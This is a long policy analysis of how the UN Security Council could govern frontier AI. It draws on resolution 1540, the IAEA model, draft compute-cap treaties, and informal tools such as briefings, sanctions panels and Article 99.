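Here too, a committee of the whole Council collects reports. The Council created it for two years but has kept extending its mandate, most recently until 2032. In 2022 the committee's chair reported significant progress but called full implementation "a long-term task", according to the United Nations. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, BWC ISU (2022), cited figures showing that 61% of the possible measures were on record worldwide for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons. After eighteen years, states had therefore done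 least about biological weapons, the kind AI is most likely to help with. Even these figures may overstate progress, since a law can be on record without anyone enforcing it.

### The dispute over Council law-making

Resolution 1540 took about seven months to prepare. The United States spent nearly three months on a first draft, three more persuading the other permanent members and one winning over the elected members, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Countries outside the Council heard that a few governments were writing laws for them in private, and several demanded an open debate. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak in that debate, according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004).

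Many of them objected that they had not consented. A state is normally bound by a treaty only if it joins, and its parliament usually has a say. Pakistan complained of duties that "sovereign legislatures have not freely accepted", and India said it would not accept norms prescribed from outside on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. In *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, Iran's representative said the Charter did not allow the Council to act as "a global legislature". Musmeci (2023) discusses a legal version of this objection, that Chapter VII lets the Council deal only with specific situations.

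The usual reply is that states consented when they joined the UN and accepted Article 25. Article 39 also doesn't require a threat to come from one place. Algeria took a middle position, saying the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate but accepting an exception because no treaty adequately dealt with terrorists who obtain such weapons.

Pakistan's complaint about representation was harder to answer. Pakistan pointed out that the five members with vetoes also kept nuclear weapons, so they would be supervising everyone else. India asked, "Who will monitor the monitors?" The sponsors revised their draft three times after consulting other states, and France stressed that the Council would set goals and let each country choose its own laws. Consultation helps with the complaint that nobody was listening, but it does not change who has a veto.

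Pakistan also argued that the danger was real but "not imminent", and therefore not a threat to the peace under Article 39. Britain replied that Al-Qaeda had experimented with chemicals and toxins, and that attackers had already used sarin in Tokyo and anthrax in the United States. It argued that only the Council could act quickly enough and that countries should not have to wait for a tragedy. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be better but thought negotiations could take years.

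Both sides had a point. A treaty would almost certainly have taken longer than seven months. Pakistan hoped that negotiations would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities", but 22 years later no general treaty has replaced the resolution. Later in the Security Council record, another delegate warned that a body used to temporary and immediate problems is badly suited to making lasting arrangements.

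Legal scholars were more welcoming than many governments. Szasz, a former UN lawyer, argued in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) that the new power could be valuable if used prudently, because treaty-making had become too slow for urgent problems. Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), also thought the Council could make general rules, but only to protect peace and security and in proportion to the threat. Chesterman wrote *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2004) as a discussion paper for a panel on the question that Austria helped convene that year.

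Szasz's point about speed is the best argument for Council legislation on AI, since a treaty could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. But a detailed resolution could go out of date just as quickly. Under Talmon's condition of proportionality, a ban on one dangerous use would be much easier to defend than a licensing system for every large AI model.

All fifteen members voted for resolution 1540, including Pakistan, although it told the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". Pakistan had secured changes that made the text easier to accept, including a clarification that the duties would not apply to past events.

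### Does resolution 1540 already cover AI help with biological weapons?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus for use as a weapon and gets useful advice. Resolution 1540 already requires his government to outlaw what he is trying to do, whether he learned the method from AI, a textbook or a friend. States must also outlaw assisting him or acting as his accomplice, so a programmer who knowingly adapted a model for him would be breaking the law in any country that had complied with the resolution.

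The duty to prohibit assistance is harder to apply to the company behind the chatbot. The company would normally count as a non-state actor, which the resolution defines as a person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. But criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know what he is helping with, and a company with millions of users may not know what one of them is planning. A prosecutor might have a case if the company had ignored repeated warnings about the man. Otherwise the duty probably does not cover it.

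States must also control "related materials", which include technology useful for designing or producing the weapons if it appears in the relevant international arrangements or on national control lists. An AI model could therefore fall under resolution 1540 if a government put it on such a list. The United States listed the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would scrap the rule. Models that anyone can download would be harder to include, because export controls generally exempt information already in the public domain.

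On this reading, the resolution covers the attacker and anyone who knowingly helps him, but mostly leaves out careless developers. The Council could close this gap with a short follow-up. It said in 2004 that it would take further decisions if necessary. It could now decide that "technology" includes AI models that give substantial help with these weapons, and require states to make developers test for such help. This would be a more modest version of what Morocco suggested in 2025. Someone would still have to decide how much help is substantial, but the Council would not have to declare frontier AI as a whole a threat.

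### Adapting resolution 1540 to frontier AI

Addressing loss of control would need a more ambitious resolution. The table adapts the main duties of resolution 1540 to prevent anyone from building frontier AI without government supervision.

| Duty in resolution 1540 | Version for frontier AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons (paragraph 1) | Give no money, chips or data-centre space to unlicensed developers | The government that wants its companies to succeed also issues the licences |
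| Pass and enforce laws against making or acquiring the weapons, or helping someone do so (paragraph 2) | Make it a crime to train or release a frontier model without a licence, or to help someone do so | Defining a frontier model |
| Account for dangerous materials and protect them (paragraph 3a–b) | Register large groups of AI chips and protect models from theft | Outsiders cannot check the register |
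| Control borders and exports (paragraph 3c–d) | License exports of chips and restrict transfers of models | Anyone can send a model abroad over the internet |
| Report to a committee (paragraph 4) | Report on licences, chips and serious incidents | Governments can leave out secret projects |
| Leave existing treaties unchanged (paragraph 5) | No real equivalent | No treaty limits frontier AI |

The last row is important because a resolution on frontier AI would have to supply most of what resolution 1540 left to existing treaties and lists. The Council could keep resolution 1540 short because treaties already dealt with states and the lists named many dangerous materials.

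Members complained about the definitions in 2004, even with the treaties in place. South Africa warned that without a clear list of controlled items, the rules could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. A vague definition of frontier AI would cause similar trouble for weather forecasters and drug companies, which also use powerful computers.

Proposed rules usually set limits on computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would also ban groups of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, unless they are in monitored buildings.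 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) similarly sets one threshold for a moratorium and another for regulation.

Such limits are easy to write but would need lowering as training methods improve. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given result every year, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve what now takes 8 × 10²⁴, about twice what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods too, and would let a technical body revise the rules. If the Council gave the job of revising them to a committee like the 1540 committee, which works by consensus, any of the fifteen members could block a lower limit.

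Verification is another problem, because resolution 1540 has no inspectors. New Zealand predicted in 2004 that a proper verification system would be very hard to set up through a Council resolution. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to AI chips, since owners could probably get around remote monitoring. They also say it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is helping with dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for that difficulty to matter much, but AI agents have improved considerably since then.

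Governments would be especially reluctant to admit inspectors to military data centres. When Pakistan voted for resolution 1540, it said it would not accept any demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections". The Council forced Iraq to accept inspectors in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war.

If the new resolution kept the 2004 definition of a non-state actor, it would not cover state-run projects. A company could fall outside the rules by working under a government contract, and a government could take over a laboratory and do the same work itself. South Africa objected in 2004 that the draft ignored proliferation by states. Treaties at least covered much of that gap for the older weapons. Drafters who removed the exemption for states from an AI resolution would be trying to impose arms control on the great powers.

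The United States and China would then have to vote for limits on their own industries, or at least abstain. The United States is unlikely to do so at present. In the General Assembly session that began in September 2025, it opposed even a non-binding resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. An AI equivalent of Resolution 1540 would demand more of the permanent members than of other states, whereas 1540 itself required little of them that they were not already doing.

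### Reporting violations on the nuclear model

Many proposals for AI rely on a treaty negotiated between countries rather than on Council legislation. An agency would check that countries were complying with the treaty and report serious violations to the Council. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the agency monitor their nuclear material. Scher and colleagues quote the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million, much less than AI companies spend on data centres.

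Inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 countries. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, the board calls on a state to correct any breach of its commitments, and reports the breach to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force.

North Korea shows how little a report to the Council may achieve. The agency asked to inspect sites where it suspected undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused. The agency's board reported the country to the Council in April 1993. In May the Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years and then collapsed. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The board reported it again the next month, and the Council still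 imposed no sanctions. The Council first imposed them in 2006, when North Korea tested long-range missiles and then a nuclear bomb.

The Council responded faster to Iran. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council ordered it to suspend enrichment in July and imposed sanctions in December. These banned the supply of certain nuclear equipment and froze the assets of named people and companies. The Council might take similar measures against an AI laboratory. The sanctions on Iran probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which the Council lifted most of them. They returned in September 2025, but Russia and China deny that this was lawful.

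In both cases the agency gave the Council a finding by outside inspectors that a country had broken a specific promise. The Council has no such findings for AI, and a complaint carries much less weight without one. Russia had none to support its 2022 complaint about laboratories in Ukraine, because the Biological Weapons Convention lets a country complain directly to the Council but has no inspectorate.

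Neither North Korea nor Iran has a veto. The non-proliferation treaty also exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, which are the Council's permanent members, from the inspections it requires of other countries. That bargain still makes some sense for nuclear weapons, because fewer nuclear powers mean fewer ways for a nuclear war to start. It makes much less sense for loss of control over AI, because if the countries with the most capable systems were exempt, the agency would not inspect the likeliest sources of the danger.

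The Council could also act too slowly. In the Iranian case, it took about five months to issue an order after receiving a report, and an AI company could finish a training run in that time.

### What published proposals ask of the Council

Scher and colleagues propose a specific but limited role for the Security Council. The United States and China would lead a coalition through a separate executive council. A country accused of a violation would have to respond within days. The executive council could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. It could then take its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as the body that supervises the Chemical Weapons Convention can.

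If that failed, members could sabotage or even bomb facilities to stop someone from building artificial superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they should first try other steps, such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council. Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. But that article refers to a state under armed attack, and most international lawyers would not extend it to an AI system that might be completed next year. Under Article 103, a new treaty could not override the Charter's ban on force. The coalition would need Council authorisation under Article 42 to attack a country that had not agreed to such action, so the Council matters more to the plan than its listing as a preliminary step suggests.

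Other proposals follow the nuclear model more loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites escalation to the Council as part of the nuclear precedent, but for AI it relies more on trade restrictions and on chips that switch themselves off when they exceed a limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes referring serious or repeated violations to "a multilateral enforcement body", and the offender could lose access to shared computing power. Countries might agree to this penalty more readily than to UN sanctions, but it would hardly hurt a country with plenty of its own chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for an International AI Agency and an agreement to track chips, which governments would build up to gradually.

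In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, American law professors Martin and Kelly (2025) propose starting with a narrower treaty. Its binding rules would cover only how companies develop frontier models and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match people across most kinds of thinking. They admit that compliance would be far harder to verify than with nuclear weapons, but argue that the ban on biological weapons has reduced the danger from those weapons despite weak enforcement. They suggest that the leading AI countries could begin with an agreement among themselves.

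In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) is more sceptical about enforcement. He considers a scenario in which the NATO countries and China sign an agreement, and assumes that violations might lead to sanctions or be taken to the Security Council, as with most treaties. He concludes that the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. He also describes a technical alternative in which each signatory would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. If engineers could make such a system reliable, the response to a violation by the United States or China would no longer have to go through the Council, where either could veto it.

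## What can the Council do while its permanent members disagree?

A permanent member can veto any binding rule on AI, but several useful steps need no resolution. The Council's president can arrange a briefing, a few members can run an expert group, and the Secretary-General can warn the Council on their own initiative. These steps cannot compel a government or company to do anything, and they are better suited to dealing with the use of AI in war than with a model that escapes its developer's control.

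### Five gaps

The Center on International Cooperation made the case for working this way in *Aware but Unwired*, which it published two weeks before France's meeting on loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the Council knows a good deal about AI but has few ways to turn that knowledge into decisions. It names five gaps:

- The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI's risks.
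- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm that involves AI.
- It has not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, from mediation to monitoring sanctions.

Because the permanent members would not agree on a new committee or agenda item, the center recommends adapting what the Council already has. It suggests recurring briefings, AI analysis in country files, more use of expert bodies to track violations that involve technology, and a clearer position on Article 39.

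This is sensible advice about what members could get, but the existing tools are limited. Nearly all of them deal with countries at war or under sanctions, and no country file covers an AI laboratory in San Francisco. Members could fill some gaps by finding experts or adopting better software, without settling any dispute, but naming who is responsible for an attack is a political decision, however good the briefing.

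| Option | Whose consent | What it would produce | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular AI briefings | That month's president; nine votes if a member objects | Current information and a public record | A president with other priorities |
| Informal expert group | The members who want it | Private analysis and a chair's summary | Members who stay away, or a chair whose term ends |
| AI analysis in country files | The Secretary-General for his own reports; a resolution for a mission's mandate | Facts about one war, and tasks for peacekeepers | A veto, a reluctant host government or lack of money |
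| Sanctions panels that track AI | Nobody, if the panel's mandate already covers the violation; otherwise a resolution | Evidence against named violators | A veto when the panel comes up for renewal |
| Briefings by the UN scientific panel | The president and the panel; nine votes if a member objects | Independent evidence on frontier AI | The panel's lack of a military mandate |
| Article 99 warning | The Secretary-General alone | A meeting and worldwide attention | Fewer than nine votes for the agenda, or a veto of any response |

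### Briefings and the expert group

The regular briefings that Slovenia asked for would need a series of willing Council presidents. Security Council Report suggests copying an arrangement from 2021, when Ireland, Kenya and Mexico held the presidency in successive months and promised to make women, peace and security a priority in all three. Other countries later made the same promise, and more than 20 current and former members, including permanent members, have endorsed it. A similar group for AI could hold an open debate every year, and each president could leave the next a note on what it had learned.

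Members can make such a promise without anyone's approval, but it isn't binding, and Security Council Report found that members followed through unevenly on the 2021 commitments. Turnover is another problem, since only France, of the four countries behind the December 2025 joint statement, will still be on the Council in 2027. France and Latvia would be the obvious pair to start a group.

Council members can form an informal expert group without a resolution or the agreement of all fifteen members. The group on protecting civilians, which Britain started in 2009, is a good model for the technology group that first met in November 2026. The civilian protection group meets mainly before the Council renews a mission's mandate, hears from the UN's humanitarian office and leaves negotiations to others. In some informal expert groups, the chair circulates a summary of the issues without recording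 who said what, so diplomats can explore ideas before their governments have taken a position.

AI companies might also disclose more in closed meetings. In October 2021 Kenya and a UN office brought Facebook, TikTok and Twitter to a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech, and Security Council Report thinks they spoke more candidly there than they would have in public. Engineers from OpenAI and Hugging Face could similarly explain the July 2026 break-in to Council members. But companies could also use a private session to lobby unchallenged, so the chair would need to invite independent experts too.

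Better information does not necessarily change votes. The Council has had an informal expert group on climate change since 2020, but Russia vetoed a general resolution on the subject in 2021.

### Country files and sanctions panels

Peacekeepers have the most immediate use for AI analysis. In July 2022, amid growing hostility towards the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, peacekeepers and civilians died in violent protests, and about 400 UN vehicles could not move safely. In Lebanon that December, a disinformation campaign preceded an attack that killed one peacekeeper. In 2024 surveys, 44% of personnel in the four largest missions reported that misinformation and disinformation were growing around them. These figures come from Security Council Report, which does not say how much of the material AI produced. Missions that already collect false stories could also record which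 ones were AI-generated, giving Council members evidence to add to what are now mostly warnings.

The UN has some of the tools, including Unite Wave, which analyses FM radio broadcasts in dozens of local languages to find misinformation and hate speech. The Secretary-General could include the results in his regular reports on each country without anyone's approval. Council members removed a request for something similar from the October 2024 presidential statement, but they did not forbid it.

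The Council needs a resolution to give orders to a mission, and any permanent member can veto it. But the climate cases showed that permanent members seldom veto a whole mission over one paragraph. Host governments are a more practical obstacle. In August 2021 China argued that peacekeepers should consult the host country before using technology for reconnaissance or surveillance. Consultation protects people from foreign spying, but it also lets a government that is attacking its own citizens object to surveillance.

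Sanctions panels are small teams of independent experts who investigate violations for the Council, and one has already reported on military AI. In March 2021 the panel on Libya reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made loitering munition, had been used there. It classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It treated their supply as a breach of the arms embargo, and it needed no new mandate on AI because the embargo covered weapons of every kind. The panel did not establish that a drone had picked a human target by itself, and the manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 could do so.

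Panels elsewhere could do the same, especially if each included someone who can examine software. But the Council has to renew their mandates, so a permanent member can end an investigation without discussing AI by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel. Sanctions committees also work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can keep a name off a list.

### Where the expertise could come from

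The Council can use the UN's scientific panel on AI instead of building its own scientific staff. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Council on 24 November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. The Council's president could invite Yoshua Bengio or another panel member each year when the panel publishes its report.

However, the General Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI. Its members can tell the Council how an AI agent escaped from a test, but their mandate doesn't cover explaining how an army's targeting software works.

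The UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva could make progress on military AI while the Council's permanent members disagree. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from all five permanent members. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI, a project on armed groups that misuse the technology, and voluntary guidelines for companies. Its director, Robin Geiss, said AI was spreading into so many military tasks that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

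The United States contributed even though it had voted against appointing the scientific panel a few months before the centre opened. It may object less to UN research than to bodies that might grow into regulators, or it may want some influence over research on armies. Either way, any permanent member would find it harder to dismiss a briefing from Geneva as the work of a hostile institution.

### Raising the alarm

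Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that in his opinion "may threaten" international peace and security. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting, though members still have to adopt the agenda.

Secretaries-General have rarely invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter explicitly. Guterres did so on 6 December 2023 over the war in Gaza. Two days later the Council voted on a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire. Thirteen members supported it, Britain abstained and the United States vetoed it. His warning forced governments to take a public position unusually quickly for the Council, but it did not stop the war.

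The article covers matters that "may threaten" peace, so it suits a danger that has not yet caused harm. A Secretary-General could use it about a training run that experts considered reckless, without proving that it was a threat to the peace. Guterres called runaway AI an existential threat in September 2026 but is not known to have invoked the article over it. He had reason for caution, since a formal warning followed by nothing would weaken the next one. His successor will have another reason for caution, because a permanent member can veto a Secretary-General's reappointment.

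Security Council Report proposes a less public version, in which the Secretary-General or his officials could ask to speak under "any other business" at the Council's closed consultations, where a subject can generally be raised without consensus. In October 2023, UN officials asked to brief members that way on the difficulties of withdrawing peacekeepers from Mali, and Brazil, then Council president, arranged it. The same route would work for an attack on a UN mission by a swarm of AI-guided drones.

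A country that suffers an AI incident can also write to the Council. In September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, the Lebanese government sent the Council a letter accusing Israel of a large-scale cyber attack. The Council held a formal meeting at the request of Algeria, then a member. At the meeting, Russia recommended a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents, which the General Assembly's cyber talks had created. More than 120 countries had joined the directory by October 2025.

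Australia could have followed Lebanon's example and complained to the Council after the Medicare breach. Lebanon's region was already on the agenda, but a friendly Council president could have put Australia's complaint under "Maintenance of international peace and security". At a meeting, American diplomats would have had to explain OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach in public. Australia presumably did not want to embarrass an ally over a minor incident. It is campaigning for a Council seat, and the Stimson Center reports that at the 2025 debate it suggested the Council could lead by example on transparency.

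### Ways round a veto

A procedural vote can create a subcommittee as well as put a subject on the agenda. In September 1959 the Council voted ten to one to set up a subcommittee to examine reports of fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against and said it had vetoed the proposal, but the president ruled that the vote was procedural, so the veto did not apply. In theory nine members could create a committee on AI in the same way.

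The permanent members can counter this, because at San Francisco in 1945 the great powers declared that they could also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural. Critics call this the "double veto". The 1959 ruling shows that a determined Council president can sometimes overcome it, but all five permanent members have an interest in keeping the double veto. A committee that the United States or China considered illegal would also learn little about companies based in that country.

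Since April 2022, a veto has had a small political consequence. Under resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein promoted, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days of a veto to debate the situation concerned. The country that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to speak. The first such debate took place in June 2022, after China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Both defended their votes, and the sanctions were still not adopted.

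A General Assembly debate after a veto would add little on AI, because the Assembly can already discuss the subject at any time. The debate also happens only if a permanent member casts a veto, and governments usually block drafts in private, as someone did with the annual science briefing in 2024. Sponsors would therefore have to force a vote they expected to lose. Ireland and Niger did that on climate change, and the subject became harder to raise afterwards.

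Under the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the request. The Council last used this procedure against a permanent member in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Assembly then voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not.

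A closer precedent for what an AI resolution might ask dates from May 1951, when the Assembly recommended that every state stop sending arms, oil, nuclear materials and goods useful for making weapons to China and North Korea, which were fighting UN forces in Korea. The Assembly could recommend that states stop supplying chips to a dangerous AI project. States would not have to comply, but the most advanced chips come from so few countries that the recommendation could still have an effect if those countries agreed. Most of them are close partners of the United States, so this would be much more likely to work against a Chinese project than an American one.

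### The case for a larger role

All the options so far assume that the Council should be doing more about AI, which several governments dispute.

Supporters start with the Council's authority, which no other UN body shares. According to Borenstein and Peltz, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both told the September 2026 meeting that the world's countries had to set safeguards through the Security Council. Canada has also based its argument on this authority. An obvious objection is that the permanent members can block its use, which makes it least useful for frontier AI. It is more useful against an armed group or a small state that misuses the technology.

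The next argument is that the Council can meet at any time, because every member must keep a representative at UN headquarters, whereas talks among all UN members often take years. Singapore wants the Council to be able to coordinate countries' responses to a crisis that AI has made worse. Sceptics can point out that the Council may meet quickly but still agree slowly, as the hundred-day delay over COVID-19 showed. But in a crisis, a meeting has some value even without agreement. If a power grid failed and two countries blamed each other, their ambassadors could at least say in front of witnesses what they knew.

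The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members. Guterres has told the Council that the most capable countries carry the greatest responsibility, and both countries have to listen to other governments' questions on peace and security more regularly there than anywhere else. They can also talk through their own incident channel once it exists, but the Council includes thirteen other members, and an American or Chinese incident may affect some of them.

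### The case against

The most common objection is that the Council is unrepresentative. The Stimson Center notes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. Egypt and India have long made this argument on other subjects. Supporters reply that open debates let other countries speak and that elected members have votes. But most countries can speak without being able to vote, so these replies do not justify the Council writing general rules for AI. The objection is no stronger for a decision about one mission or embargo than for the rest of the Council's work.

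A related objection is that permanent members would be judging their own industries. India and Kenya made similar complaints over resolution 1540 and climate change. The best reply is that any forum able to restrain the leading AI companies must include the governments that protect them. In *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, Manulak (2026) is more hopeful about the UN in general and suggests that a world with several great powers may help it overcome old barriers to collective security. That description does not yet fit frontier AI very well, because two countries build nearly all the leading models.

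At the November 2024 meeting on ransomware, China argued that the Council lacks the expertise to discuss the subject, which it called "highly specialized and technical", and said it preferred more practical discussions elsewhere. The Center on International Cooperation agrees that the Council lacks expertise but concludes that it should get better advice. Russia raised a harder objection in June 2024, that as long as nobody can reliably trace cyber attacks, a Council discussion may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". Russia evidently thinks some of these discussions are worth having, since it spoke at length three months later about the pager explosions in Lebanon.

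Brazil, Egypt and Russia also fear that a more active Council would weaken the forums where every country has a say. Some supporters of a Council role share part of this worry. Switzerland, for example, told the Council in 2024 that developing rules of behaviour was the Assembly's prerogative. The Center on International Cooperation hopes that the Assembly's new AI bodies will eventually bring together agreements made among smaller groups of countries, which will not happen if governments do their serious work elsewhere.

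Security Council Report points to the Council's work on small arms as a precedent. The Netherlands brought the subject to the Council in 1999. Two years later, a conference of all UN members adopted a programme of action on the illegal trade, covering national laws, the marking of weapons and the care of stockpiles. The Council left those rules to the conference and dealt with particular wars through embargoes, investigators and disarmament programmes. It had been restricting weapons in individual conflicts for years before it adopted its first general resolution on small arms in 2013.

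The same division could work for AI, with the Assembly discussing general rules while the Council keeps dangerous systems out of places like Darfur. However, several permanent members are among the world's largest arms exporters, and in all that time the Council has restricted who may buy weapons in a particular war but has never limited what those exporters produce.
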